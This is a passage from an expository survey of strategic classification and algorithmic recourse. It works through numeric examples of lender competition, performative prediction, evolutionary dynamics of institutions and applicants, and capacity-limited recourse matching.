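| Recourse cost for a true score of 0.4 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| Share of loans that default | 17% | 33% |
| Lenders' combined payoff | 0.167 | 0 |
| Applicants' average payoff | 0.233 | 0.567 |

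With one lender, an applicant with a true score of 0.4 gives up because the recourse cost exceeds the value of acceptance, which is 1. With two lenders, the same applicant gets the loan at a recourse cost of 0.67, for a net gain of 0.33. Social burden, the average recourse cost of people who would repay, falls from 1.08 with one lender to 0.25 with two.

Loans double, but defaults quadruple, from 5.6% to 22.2% of all applicants. Lenders lose 0.167 on the additional borrowers, which cancels everything they earn on applicants above 0.667. The model has no interest rates, so the lenders bear this loss themselves. Real lenders would probably charge more interest to cover it, so reliable borrowers would pay part of it.

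It also leaves out the harm a default does to the borrower. If each default cost the borrower 2 and nobody changed their behaviour, the additional defaults would cancel the applicants' entire gain.

Hardt and colleagues assume that applicants never change their qualifications by changing their features. If applicants in the example did become more qualified this way, competition would push the threshold even lower, to about 0.478, because those who reached it would be safer borrowers than before. Total improvement would be the same as with one lender, since in both cases a fifth of applicants would improve by 0.1 on average. But with competition, the people improving would start with scores between 0.278 and 0.478, rather than between 0.667 and 0.867.

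### Applicants who qualify everywhere

Someone with a true score of 0.9 can get a loan from either lender without changing anything. In the model, this person goes to the lender with the lower threshold, and the zero-profit result depends on that assumption.

Suppose instead that people who already meet both thresholds choose at random. If both lenders set their thresholds at 0.533 and one raises its threshold to 0.667, that lender keeps half of the people above 0.667 and gets rid of everyone else. Its payoff rises from 0 to 0.083, so 0.533 is no longer an equilibrium.

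Competition now lowers the threshold only to 0.767. Applicants who inflate their scores to reach the threshold are profitable on average when it is above 0.767, so each lender wants to attract them by setting a slightly lower threshold than the other, but below 0.767 they are unprofitable and each lender would rather leave them to the other. Each lender earns 0.076, and the applicant with a true score of 0.4 again gives up.

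Neither assumption about well-qualified applicants is obviously right. Applicants who are unsure of their score have a reason to prefer the lower threshold, even if they would probably meet the higher one. But strong applicants also care about interest rates, and a strict lender with few defaults can afford to offer lower ones. A second lender seems more likely to lower the threshold somewhat than to lower it all the way to 0.533.

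### Many firms, and firms that collude

Hardt and colleagues also study a market in which each person picks one of C firms at random, regardless of the firms' rules. Each firm has at most 1/C of the power that a single firm would have. When C is large, a firm's choice of rule hardly affects the data, so it does best to fit its rule to the existing data. If all the firms use the same rule in equilibrium, that rule approaches a performatively stable one as C grows.

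In the lending example, the stable thresholds run from 0.767 to 0.867, far above 0.533. Two firms can therefore be better for applicants than a thousand. In the two-firm model, a firm that lowers its threshold wins applicants, but in the random-choice market it wins nobody. Applicants benefit from having several lenders mainly if they compare thresholds and act on what they find. (The many-firm result also assumes a loss that varies smoothly with people's data. An accept-or-reject rule doesn't satisfy this, so the result is only a rough guide to lending.)

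If the firms collude, for instance because the same investors own them, they regain the power of a single firm and choose the performatively optimal rule, which in the example is a threshold of 0.867. As in the accept-or-recourse game, lenders that compete repeatedly can sustain such an agreement. If undercutting once would end all future profits, two lenders keep to 0.867 as long as each values the next round at least half as much as the current one. With ten lenders, each would have to value it at least 90% as much.

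### Whether the rules settle

Lenders that keep retraining their models may never reach one of these equilibria. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) studies whether retraining leads to an equilibrium when firms' data depend on one another's rules. In one example, applicants tailor their applications to several universities' admissions policies at once.

They distinguish two outcomes. In a *performatively stable equilibrium*, each firm's rule is the best one for the data that all the rules together have produced. In a Nash equilibrium, each firm also takes into account how changing its own rule would change the data. Their main condition uses the quantity

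ρ = √(Σ (βᵢγᵢ/α)²),

where the sum runs over the firms. For firm i, γᵢ measures how far its data move when the firms' rules change, and βᵢ how strongly a shift in the data changes the direction in which it wants to adjust its rule. α measures how sharply losses rise when firms move away from their best rules.

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one performatively stable equilibrium, and each round of retraining closes at least a fraction 1 − ρ of the firms' remaining distance to it. The guarantee for a Nash equilibrium requires ρ to be below 1/2 and places further conditions on how the data respond to the rules.

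If βᵢγᵢ/α is 0.3 for every firm, then ρ is 0.3 × √n for n firms. A stable equilibrium is therefore guaranteed for up to eleven firms, and a Nash equilibrium for no more than two. Equilibria may still exist with more firms. Adding firms makes the condition harder to meet only if each new firm adds influence of its own. In the random-choice market, the firms divide a fixed amount of influence, so ρ stays the same however many firms there are.

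Undercutting violates a more basic assumption, that a small change in the rules causes only a small change in the data. When both lenders have a threshold of 0.60 and one lowers its threshold to 0.599, its share of applicants jumps from half to all. These theorems therefore don't apply to the two-lender game. Narang and colleagues also treat applicants' responses as part of how the data shift, and leave the combined game between firms and applicants to future work.

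Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, drop the smoothness assumption by changing the definition of stability. Their firms use *no-regret* learning methods, which over time do about as well on average as the best single rule would have done on the same data. If every firm learns this way, the mixture of all the rules they have used is stable, meaning that no firm could have lowered its average loss on those data by sticking to one rule. This holds for any number of firms and however strongly people react.

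Knowing the average threshold is of limited use to an applicant, because the thresholds themselves may never stop moving. Someone who has spent four months reaching a target needs to know the threshold on the day they reapply, and they can't infer it from an average over past thresholds. The standard no-regret methods also need a convex loss function, and a lender's payoff from accepting or rejecting people isn't convex.

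### Limited capacity, different data and loyal customers

The undercutting argument assumes that a lender can serve everyone it attracts. If each lender in the example can lend to only a sixth of all applicants and serves them in random order, both are at capacity with a threshold of 0.867. Lowering the threshold would give a lender a longer queue and slightly worse borrowers without letting it make more loans, so neither lender lowers it.

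If each lender can lend to at most a third of applicants, no common threshold is an equilibrium. Above 0.533, both have spare capacity, so either can gain by lowering its threshold. At 0.533, both are at capacity and earn nothing, but either could earn 0.083 by raising its threshold to 0.867 and lending to good applicants its rival has no capacity to serve.

An institution that must fill a fixed number of places can't undercut. In Jabbari's model, for example, the threshold is whatever score fills those places. Baek and colleagues model employers with limited interview capacity and show that, in every equilibrium, the number of firms interviewing a candidate rises in steps with the candidate's score. In one of their examples, scores are evenly spread and each of two firms can interview 20% of applicants. If the score is the candidate's chance of passing the interview, the firms again interview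 different people, all with scores above 0.6.

Differences in data weaken undercutting in another way. If lenders score people differently, a lender that slightly lowers its threshold gains only the few applicants who were already close to choosing it, instead of the whole market. Its score will overrate some of them, as in the winner's curse.

Loyal customers can prevent the thresholds from settling. Suppose 15% of applicants always use one lender, 15% always use the other, and the rest choose whichever has the lower threshold. The lenders undercut each other until the threshold reaches about 0.564, where a lender earns more by returning to 0.867 and serving only its loyal customers, for a profit of 0.025. Its rival then raises its own threshold to just below 0.867, and the undercutting starts again. Recourse advice based on a threshold of 0.6 could therefore stop working when the thresholds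 rise.

Undercutting also works only if applicants know about the lower threshold, so competition gives a lender a reason to publish its threshold or send out recourse offers. Olckers and Walsh's lone provider has no such reason to advertise.

### When users want accuracy

In studies of competition between providers of predictions, users want accurate predictions about themselves. People seeking recourse want to be accepted whether or not they would repay, and this difference can reverse the studies' results.

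*A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025) assumes that each user picks at random among the providers that predict them correctly, and that providers maximise their market share. When two firms use thresholds and people with higher scores are more likely to be positive cases, each firm's best choice is one of two thresholds. The firms usually choose different ones, and the market settles after one round of updates.

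If nobody in the lending example inflates their score and each user only wants a correct forecast of whether they will repay, the formula gives thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3. For users who score between the two, one firm predicts that they will repay and the other that they won't, so one firm is always right. Each firm gets 44% of users, compared with 37.5% if both used the most accurate threshold of 0.5. The share of users with at least one correct prediction rises from 75% to 89%.

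Lenders can't divide the market like this, because the stricter firm would keep its customers only if people who won't repay preferred a firm that predicts they won't. No loan applicant looks for a lender that will refuse them. Einav and Rosenfeld also suggest that regulators encourage firms to make their models public, which helps the firms divide users between them. Publishing lenders' models would help applicants find the lower threshold, but it could also make it easier for lenders to collude.

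Better predictions can also make users worse off. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three providers and two possible labels, where 60% of users have label 1. If the providers know nothing else, two of them predict 1 for everyone. The third predicts 0 for everyone, because that wins it 40% of users instead of a third. Every user then has a provider that predicts their label correctly.

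Now suppose better data divide users into two equal groups, in which 40% and 80% have label 1. A lone provider's lowest possible error rate falls from 40% to 30%. But in the second group, all three providers now predict 1, since a provider that predicted 0 would win only 20% of that group. All three are therefore wrong about one user in ten overall. In general, with m providers, some provider predicts the less common label in a group only if more than 1/m of the group has that label.

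That rule doesn't carry over to loans. If only 20% of a group would repay, no lender in the example will accept the group as it stands, however many lenders there are, because each would lose money on the other 80%. A lender could profitably serve the 20% only if it could tell them apart, perhaps with a recourse requirement that few of the others would meet. The idea behind the example is still relevant, because firms with weak data have reasons to decide differently, while better data can lead them all to the same decision and leave a rejected applicant with nothing to gain from trying a second lender.

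Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, find a similar effect among platforms that choose from a shared pool of AI models. In one example, the platforms use different models and users' average payoff is 0.85. When a good all-round model enters the pool, both platforms adopt it and the average falls to 0.84. Wei, Shi and Zhang also show that such a market may have no equilibrium in which each platform sticks to one model.

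In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) assume that users go to a familiar platform with probability τ and otherwise to the one that predicts best for them. Each platform learns only from the users it gets. If τ is at least 1/2, a platform can end up with an arbitrarily bad model for the population as a whole, even when a good one exists, because it gets no data from the people it serves badly.

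Lenders have the same problem, since they learn only from the loans they make. A bank whose customers rarely leave may have a rule that works well for those customers but poorly for newcomers, and its recourse advice would have the same error. The paper proposes that platforms query their rivals' models about users the platforms don't see themselves. This works if the rivals are good enough, for example when one is a known market leader or most of them perform well on the whole population. A bank that tried this would learn which applicants its rivals accept, but would still not know which applicants repay.

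## Many institutions that copy what works

A bank can copy the lending rules of competitors that are doing well, even if it can't see whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Applicants can also copy one another. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, by Couto, Barsotti and Santos, models large populations of institutions and applicants that adapt in this way. Strategies with above-average payoffs become more common and the others decline, without anyone working out a best response.

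### Evolutionary game theory

The method comes from biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* introduces it with the biologist Ronald Fisher's account of the sex ratio. Whichever sex is rarer has the higher fitness, so the ratio settles at equal numbers. The payoff from each sex depends on how common it is.

*Replicator dynamics* describe how the shares of different strategies change in such a situation. The equation is

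rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄),

where xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, fᵢ is that strategy's payoff and f̄ is the population's average payoff. In biology the payoff is reproductive success. In the lending model it is money or its equivalent, and strategies spread by imitation. A strategy that nobody uses stays unused, because there is nobody to copy.

A population is in an *evolutionarily stable state* if its mix of strategies returns to what it was after any small disturbance.

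### Strategies and payoffs

An institution can set a Low, Medium or High threshold. With a Low threshold, it accepts everyone, including bad risks that a Medium threshold would exclude, so Couto and colleagues drop the Low option from the analysis.

Good applicants would repay a loan whatever they do. They can leave their score as it is or adapt, which means raising it at a cost of 5. Bad applicants would default unless they improve, which also costs 5. They can instead fake a better score at a cost of 1. Both improvers and fakers pass the Medium threshold. A High institution accepts only good applicants who have adapted.

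Acceptance is worth 50 to an applicant. The institution gains 10 from a repaid loan and loses 50 on a default. Each cell gives the institution's payoff first.

| | Good, doesn't adapt | Good, adapts | Bad, fakes | Bad, improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medium** | 10, 50 | 10, 45 | −50, 49 | 10, 45 |
| **High** | 0, 0 | 10, 45 | 0, −1 | 0, −5 |

### One step by hand

Suppose half of applicants are good and every strategy starts with half of its population. A Medium institution expects to earn

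0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × (−50) + 0.25 × 10 = −5.

A High institution earns 10 on each applicant who is good and has adapted. A quarter of applicants fit that description, so it earns an average of 2.5 per applicant. The average payoff across institutions is −1.25, so the share of Medium institutions changes at a rate of 0.5 × (−5 + 1.25) = −1.875. The same calculation for applicants gives the other two rows.

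| Strategy | Payoff | Payoff of the alternative | Rate of change | Share after 0.01 units of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium threshold | −5 | 2.5 | −1.875 | 48.1% |
| Good, doesn't adapt | 25 | 45 | −5 | 45% |
| Bad, fakes | 24 | 20 | +1 | 51% |

All the payoffs are now slightly different, and the next step starts from the new shares.

### The drift to strict institutions

From this starting point, every institution eventually uses the High threshold, every good applicant adapts, and every bad applicant fakes. Couto and colleagues tried 8,000 starting points, and all of them led to this outcome.

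Improvement disappears because it never gets an applicant a better decision than faking does. Medium institutions accept both fakers and improvers, High ones reject both, and faking leaves the applicant with a payoff 4 higher. As *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* notes, a strategy that is always inferior can't survive in an evolutionarily stable state. Once most bad applicants fake, Medium institutions lose money and High ones become more common, so good applicants have to adapt.

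The institutions then make no mistakes, but every good applicant pays 5 to prove something that was already true. This is the burden that Milli and colleagues found with a single provider. (Bad applicants also pay 1 to fake and get nothing for it. They would do nothing if the model gave them that option.)

There can be a second stable state, in which all institutions are Medium, good applicants don't adapt and bad applicants fake. A High institution would earn nothing there, because no good applicant reaches its threshold. Being Medium pays if the gains from good applicants exceed the losses from fakers, which requires the share of good applicants to be above

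50 / (50 + 10) ≈ 83%.

When 85% of applicants are good, 15% of starting points lead to this state. If the gain from a repaid loan doubles to 20, the share of starting points rises to 30%.

### Better detection, or recourse

In the paper's second scenario, Medium institutions detect every faker, so they never do worse than High institutions. From 96% of starting points, the system reaches a state in which all institutions are Medium, good applicants don't adapt and bad applicants improve. The exceptions probably start with too few Medium institutions. By the paper's formulas, improving is better for an applicant than faking only when more than 8% of institutions are Medium, because no other institutions accept applicants who improve.

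Perfect detection is hard to achieve at a moderate threshold, so the next scenario leaves Medium institutions open to faking. High institutions offer recourse instead, accepting bad applicants who really improve and still rejecting fakers. The only change to the payoff table is that when a High institution faces an improver, the institution now receives 10 and the applicant receives 45.

From the half-and-half starting point, all bad applicants now end up improving. About 65% of institutions are High and the rest are Medium. All good applicants still adapt, because so many institutions would otherwise reject them. Most starting points lead to a similar outcome, but some lead to a cycle that never settles.

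The paper compares outcomes by the number of correct decisions and the share of good applicants who adapt. The payoffs below, which follow from its formulas, lead to a somewhat different conclusion.

| Outcome | Institution | Good applicant | Bad applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detection or recourse | 5 | 45 | −1 |
| Medium institutions detect faking | 10 | 50 | 45 |
| Recourse, settled | 10 | 45 | 45 |
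| Recourse, average over a cycle | 4 | 46 | 45 |

Recourse greatly helps bad applicants whether or not the populations settle. Couto and colleagues consider the cycle more favourable than the settled outcome because good applicants no longer adapt. But good applicants gain only 1 on average, because any High institution they meet rejects them. Institutions earn 6 less, which leaves them worse off than without recourse.

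### Why the populations cycle

The cycle starts when Medium institutions and improvement are both common, for example with 85% of institutions Medium and only 10% of bad applicants faking. Good applicants soon stop adapting altogether. After that, two comparisons drive everything:

- A bad applicant does better by faking than by improving when more than 92% of institutions are Medium, because the risk of meeting a High one is then too small to justify the extra cost of 4.
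- An institution does better with a Medium threshold than a High one when fewer than 20% of bad applicants fake.

| Medium institutions | Bad applicants who fake | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Above 92% | Below 20% | Medium institutions and faking both spread |
| Above 92% | Above 20% | Institutions become stricter while faking still spreads |
| Below 92% | Above 20% | Institutions become stricter and faking declines |
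| Below 92% | Below 20% | Medium institutions spread again while faking still declines |

The last row leads back to the first. Institutions can't keep getting stricter, because High institutions reject all the good applicants who no longer adapt. Thresholds also rose and fell in the earlier example with loyal customers, but there the lenders were undercutting each other. Here a lender relaxes because few applicants are cheating, and more of them then start cheating again.

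Over a full cycle, the share of Medium institutions averages 92% and faking averages 20%. Institutions are indifferent between thresholds when faking is at 20%, so average faking depends on their payoffs and not on the cost of faking or improving. If a subsidy cut the cost of improving from 5 to 3, average faking would stay at 20% and the share of Medium institutions would rise to 96%. Increasing the gain from a repaid loan from 5 to 10 raises average faking from 10% to 20%, because institutions tolerate more faking before becoming strict.

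### When faster retraining backfires

Couto and colleagues multiply the institutions' equation by a number r, which sets how quickly institutions adapt compared with applicants. Changing r doesn't create or remove any stable state, but it can change which one the populations reach. With 85% good applicants, a gain of 20 per repaid loan and no recourse, 30% of starting points end with Medium institutions and universal faking when r is 1, and 52% do when r is 5.

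The paper calls this counterintuitive. The equations suggest that the outcome depends on whether institutions or good applicants adapt first. Suppose half of institutions are Medium, half of bad applicants fake and 70% of good applicants haven't adapted. Institutions have a reason to become Medium because High ones are missing so many good customers, while good applicants have a reason to adapt because half of institutions are High. If the applicants adapt first, High institutions no longer miss any good customers, and the populations end up strict. If institutions change five times as fast, more than 90% of them are Medium before most good applicants have adapted. Good applicants then no longer have a reason to adapt, and the institutions stay Medium even after every bad applicant has learned to fake.

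Each institution earns 9.5 per applicant in that state and 17 in the strict one. The fast institutions lose because they copy whatever earns the most at the moment. In the model of Zrnic and colleagues, a single provider could gain by choosing how fast to update, but they assumed that the slower side anticipates the faster one, which nobody does here.

### Copying compared with best responses

Nash equilibrium is still relevant when institutions copy what works. In replicator dynamics with two roles, every stable steady state is a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is a steady state, as *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026) notes. But knowing the equilibria doesn't tell us which one a population will reach, or whether it will reach any. The centre of the cycle, with 92% Medium institutions and 20% faking, is a Nash equilibrium, but the populations circle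 it without getting closer.

The settled recourse outcome is not fully secure either. When all good applicants adapt and all bad ones improve, Medium and High institutions earn the same, so nothing restores their shares after a disturbance. If the share of High institutions fell below 10%, the share of good applicants who adapt would start to fall too.

The model includes only a limited form of competition among institutions, although the paper describes it as accounting for direct competition. An institution's payoff depends on what applicants do, not on other institutions' thresholds. A High institution doesn't lose customers to a Medium one, and applicants it rejects can't apply to the Medium one instead. Institutions therefore have no reason to undercut one another, as the lenders did in the two-lender game, where undercutting drove thresholds down. Applicants in the model also respond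 to the overall mix of institutions, even though someone who has been offered recourse knows which institution made the offer.

Institutions also don't decide whether to offer recourse, since every High institution offers it in the last scenario. If they could choose, offering recourse would spread among High institutions because it brings in improvers at no cost and lets in no fakers. Chen and colleagues' provider withheld recourse because it couldn't be sure that offering it would let in no fakers.

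The model assumes that everyone of the same type faces the same costs, that the share of good applicants stays fixed however many bad ones improve, and that anyone can copy anyone else. *The impact of transparency and imitation over complex networks in strategic classification* (Barsotti and Santos, 2026) relaxes the last assumption for applicants, but with a single institution and one round of adaptation. In its simulation of 1,000 people, rejected applicants partly work out their own response and partly copy contacts who were also rejected.

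The effect of a vague threshold depended on whom people copied. When they copied the average of many contacts, some vagueness led the institution to accept more unqualified people, because applicants who were unsure of the threshold overshot it. When they copied their most extreme contact, vagueness reduced this problem and having more contacts made it worse. Detecting faking effectively mattered more than the shape of the network.

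### One learner and a changing population

Couto and colleagues knew of only one other study that took a similar approach to strategic classification, *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025). It models a single provider and several groups of users. Groups that receive more accurate predictions grow, perhaps because satisfied users invite their friends, and the others shrink, but no user changes their features. The provider retrains on the resulting population.

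Suppose, as an invented example, that the provider can choose between a rule that is right for 90% of group A and 60% of group B, and one with those figures reversed. If A makes up 60% of users, the rule that favours A is right 78% of the time and the other 72%, so the provider chooses the first. Group A then grows, which increases that rule's accuracy advantage, and B eventually disappears. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that if the provider always finds the most accurate rule available to it, only one group survives in any stable equilibrium. Several groups can coexist in an unstable equilibrium, but the slightest disturbance moves the population away from it.

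The proof uses the fact that any fixed rule's overall accuracy changes linearly with the groups' shares of the population. The best rule's accuracy is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex, and its peaks lie where one group makes up the whole population.

Imperfect learning can preserve a mix of groups, for instance when each group's data offset an error the algorithm would make if trained on the other group alone. In an experiment with handwritten digits and deliberately mislabelled data, two groups coexisted stably. In another, with photographs and their mirror images, an equal mix gave 93.5% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for either group alone, but the mix was unstable. The provider could stabilise it by training as if the imbalance were reversed, so that a 60–40 population counted as 40–60.

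Users want correct predictions rather than acceptance, as in *A Market for Accuracy*, so a group whose members were all correctly refused loans would count as perfectly served and would grow.

The theory also predicts that all groups still present at equilibrium receive equally accurate predictions. Saig and Rosenfeld point out that equal treatment observed today could therefore exist because some groups were driven out earlier. An auditor who compared accuracy only among a provider's current users would miss the groups that had left.

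## Limited capacity across several providers

In the copying models, institutions can accept everyone who qualifies, and rejected applicants have nowhere else to go. Khotanlou and colleagues drop both assumptions in a paper they posted in August 2025 and later revised. In their model, places are limited, each seeker could qualify with any of several providers, and a central planner matches seekers to providers.

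### The planner's problem

At the start, every provider has rejected every seeker. Provider j has k_j places, and c_ij is seeker i's recourse cost with that provider. The planner turns each cost into a weight,

w_ij = exp(−γ·c_ij),

which is 1 if no effort is needed and falls towards 0 as the cost rises. The number γ sets how fast it falls. If γ is 100, a cost of 0.01 gives a weight of 0.37 and a cost of 0.05 gives 0.007.

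The planner then sets z_ij to 1 for each seeker it assigns to a provider, and to 0 otherwise, so as to

maximise Σ w_ij·z_ij,

giving each seeker at most one place and provider j at most k_j seekers. Khotanlou and colleagues call the result *social welfare*. They describe the problem as NP-hard because z_ij can only be 0 or 1, but ordinary linear programming solves this kind of matching problem quickly even in large markets.

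If places were unlimited, each seeker would go to the provider with the lowest recourse cost. The sum of those highest weights is *individual welfare*, and the *welfare gap* is the difference:

welfare gap = Σ (highest weight for seeker i) − social welfare.

The paper gives the planner more freedom in three layers:

1. The planner assigns seekers, and each provider's capacity is fixed.
2. The planner also decides how to divide a fixed total of K places among the providers.
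3. The planner can still move places, but pays a penalty β for each place a provider gains or loses.

If the planner can choose capacities freely, the solution is to rank seekers by their highest weight, take the top K, and create a place for each at their best provider. This closes the gap completely when there are at least as many places as seekers. Otherwise, the people left out are those who find recourse hardest.

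### How far moving places helps

The original experiments used small samples from three datasets. Two-Moon is artificial, Credit concerns defaults by credit card holders, and COMPAS concerns reoffending by criminal defendants. Four types of classifier represented four providers, and there was one place per seeker. The penalty β was 0.03, so moving one place from one provider to another incurred a total penalty of 0.06. The numbers of places moved follow from the capacities in the paper.

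| | Two-Moon | Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seekers | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Starting capacities | 2, 4, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 6, 1 | 3, 8, 1, 3 |
| Social welfare at the start, as a share of individual welfare | 93.13% | 94.42% | 95.74% |
| Places moved to close the gap | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Places moved with the penalty | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Share of individual welfare with the penalty | 99.38% | 99.10% | 98.85% |

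With another measure of recourse cost, the share for Credit started lower, at 87.04%, and moving places raised it to 98.03% despite the penalty. The revised paper adds a larger test with 200 seekers and 15 providers, in which the planner stops moving places once β reaches about 0.4.

A few moves brought most of the gain, but the starting capacities were arbitrary, and a real market might begin closer to or further from the ideal. The paper attributes the initial losses to seekers applying independently, but the experiments don't simulate that. The starting figures are the best a planner can do with those capacities, so seekers acting alone could do worse. The COMPAS result is also hard to interpret, since a defendant can't choose a more lenient court.

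The percentages depend heavily on γ, which was 10 for Two-Moon and COMPAS but 600 for Credit. If γ is 0, every weight is 1 and any assignment that places everyone scores 100%. If γ is very large, only the seekers with the lowest recourse cost affect the score. Khotanlou and colleagues prove that the score then approaches the share of those seekers who can get their best provider, so a planner might reach 100% by serving one person well. In the larger Credit test, the score fell and then rose as γ increased, and they recommend values between 50 and 150.

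### A planner that dislikes inequality

The revised paper also lets the planner favour people with poor outcomes by raising each seeker's weight to a power α, between 0 and 1, before adding them. Suppose the planner can give two seekers weights of either 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.5 and 0.4. The plain sum is higher for the unequal pair, at 1.0 against 0.9. With α at 0.5, the sums are 1.26 and 1.34, so the planner chooses the more equal pair.

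Raising exp(−γc) to the power α does less for equality than it seems to, because the result is exp(−αγc), and the inequality-averse planner is therefore solving the original problem with a smaller γ. The original problem favours unequal costs. If γ is 1, two seekers with costs of 1 each have a total weight of 0.74, while two with costs of 0 and 2 have a total weight of 1.14. Lowering α narrows that difference but never reverses it.

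As α approaches 0, the planner places as many seekers as possible and then minimises their total cost, regardless of how that cost is distributed among them. Khotanlou and colleagues describe this limit as giving priority to the worst-off seeker, but that would require the planner to maximise the lowest weight directly.

### If providers care whom they serve

The planner makes assignments as if providers had no preferences of their own, and Khotanlou and colleagues leave strategic providers to future work. In an invented example of what this leaves out, providers A and B have one place each.

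| | Weight at A | Weight at B |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Seeker 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The planner sends seeker 1 to B and seeker 2 to A, for a total of 1.5. The reverse assignment would total 1.0.

Suppose A prefers seeker 1, perhaps because seeker 1 is the safer borrower. Seeker 1 also prefers A, so both gain by ignoring the plan and dealing with each other. Seeker 2 is left with B, and the total falls to 1.0. If A preferred seeker 2 instead, it would turn seeker 1 away and the plan would stay in place.

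Gale and Shapley (1962), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, call an assignment unstable if some applicant and some college would both rather have each other than what the assignment gives them. A *stable matching* has no such pair. They prove that one always exists by describing a procedure that finds it, known as *deferred acceptance*:

1. Every applicant applies to their favourite college.
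2. Each college puts the applicants it likes best on a waiting list, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
3. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and each college again keeps the best of its old and new applicants.
4. When nobody has anywhere left to apply, the colleges admit everyone on their lists.

Every applicant does at least as well this way as in any other stable matching. In the example, both seekers apply to A, which keeps seeker 1, and seeker 2 goes to B. No other matching is stable, so no stable matching achieves the planner's total.

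Even a planner who could ban private deals would still depend on A, because A's classifier determines the recourse costs. If A made its requirements strict enough to lower seeker 2's weight below 0.2, the planner would send seeker 1 to A. For that to happen, seeker 2's recourse cost at A would have to be more than 4.5 times as high as before.

The drop from 1.5 to 1.0 also does not include A's interests. If serving seeker 1 instead of seeker 2 is worth more than 0.5 to A, in the same units, then A and the two seekers together are better off without the plan.

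If it is worth less, side payments could still make the plan stable. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012) explains that when people can pay one another freely, an allocation is stable only if no group could produce a larger surplus by itself. Everyone together counts as a group, so the total surplus must be as large as possible. Suppose the weights are money and A gains 0.3 more from seeker 1. Under the plan, A loses 0.3 and seeker 1 loses 0.1, but seeker 2 gains 0.6 and can compensate them both. A lender might arrange part of this compensation by charging seeker 2 a higher interest rate. The Academy notes that using prices to allocate places at a state school would meet legal and ethical objections.

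### Hiding places

A provider can also influence who comes to it by understating its capacity. Sönmez (1997), in *Manipulation via capacities in two-sided matching markets*, proves that any matching rule that always produces a stable result will sometimes reward a hospital for reporting fewer places than it has.

In another invented example, provider A has two places and provider B has one. B ranks seeker 2 first, and both providers would rather serve anyone than leave a place empty.

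| | Weight at A | Weight at B | Value to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Seeker 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Seeker 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 |

If A reports both places, deferred acceptance gives every seeker their first choice. The seekers' total is 2.1, and A earns 3 from seekers 2 and 3.

If A reports only one place, it keeps seeker 3 and rejects seeker 2, who applies to B and displaces seeker 1. Seeker 1 then applies to A and displaces seeker 3, whom B also rejects. A now earns 5 from seeker 1 alone. The seekers' total falls to 0.9, and seeker 3 gets nothing although A has an empty place.

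Institutions do underreport their capacities in practice. According to *Games with Capacity Manipulation*, this was a major concern in New York City's school choice programme before its redesign. Kojima and Pathak (2009), in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, find that the scope for such manipulation approaches zero in large markets where each applicant ranks a limited number of institutions. This result offers little reassurance where a few lenders hold most of the places.

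### The price of anarchy

The *price of anarchy* is the highest possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In the example with two seekers, it is 1.5/1.0 = 1.5 if stable matchings are the equilibria.

Anshelevich, Das and Naamad (2011), in *Anarchy, Stability, and Utopia*, prove that the maximum total benefit is at most twice that of the worst stable matching if both sides value each match equally, or if everyone agrees on how much each possible partner is worth. Without some such structure, the ratio has no upper limit. In their simulations, though, even the worst stable matchings usually achieved more than 90% of the maximum. These results count the benefits to both sides, whereas Khotanlou and colleagues count only the benefits to seekers.

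*Beyond Stability* (Fernandez Abad, Klumper and Schäfer, 2026) covers the cases between equal values and unrestricted values. For each match, divide the smaller of the two sides' values by the larger, and let μ be the lowest such ratio. A stable matching achieves at least μ/(μ + 1) of the maximum. This bound is one half if the two sides always value a match equally, and one third if one side can value a match up to twice as much as the other.

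The loss looks worse when measured in costs. *The Price of Matching Selfish Vertices* (2011) finds that, in matchings where everyone wants a low cost, the potential loss grows with the size of the market. In the two-seeker example, the planner's total weight is only 1.5 times that of the stable matching, but when the weights are converted back into recourse costs, the stable matching's total cost is 4.2 times the planner's. A recourse market can therefore look close to ideal when measured by Khotanlou and colleagues' weights while some people in it face very high costs.

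### How close a market could come

The paper gives all the weights for a version of Two-Moon with ten seekers, four providers and ten places, so we can work out what a market would do. The first three rows below are the paper's results. The other rows add assumptions about how people apply and whom providers prefer.

| How seekers get places | Total weight | Share of individual welfare |
|---|---|---|
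| Everyone gets their best provider | 5.71 | 100% |
| Planner moves some places, with a penalty | 5.66 | 99% |
| Planner uses the starting capacities | 5.50 | 96% |
| Stable matching, providers prefer low recourse costs | 5.47 to 5.49 | 96% |
| Each seeker tries only their best provider, which prefers low recourse costs | 4.45 | 78% |
| Stable matching, providers prefer high recourse costs | 3.35 | 59% |

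(The range in the fourth row arises because one seeker is indifferent between two providers.)

If providers want the people who are already closest to qualifying, the market does almost as well as the planner, because seekers and providers agree about which matches are best.

Providers that profit from improvement, like those in Olckers and Walsh or Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, may instead prefer the seekers who have to change most. If they do, the market achieves only 61% of what the planner does with the same places. This case is extreme, but it suggests that providers' preferences can matter much more than the distribution of places, which accounts for a gap of only 4% here.

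Seekers also need to be able to try again. When each pursues only the lowest-cost advice, seven of the ten aim for a provider with four places and three aim for one with two, so four people get no place.

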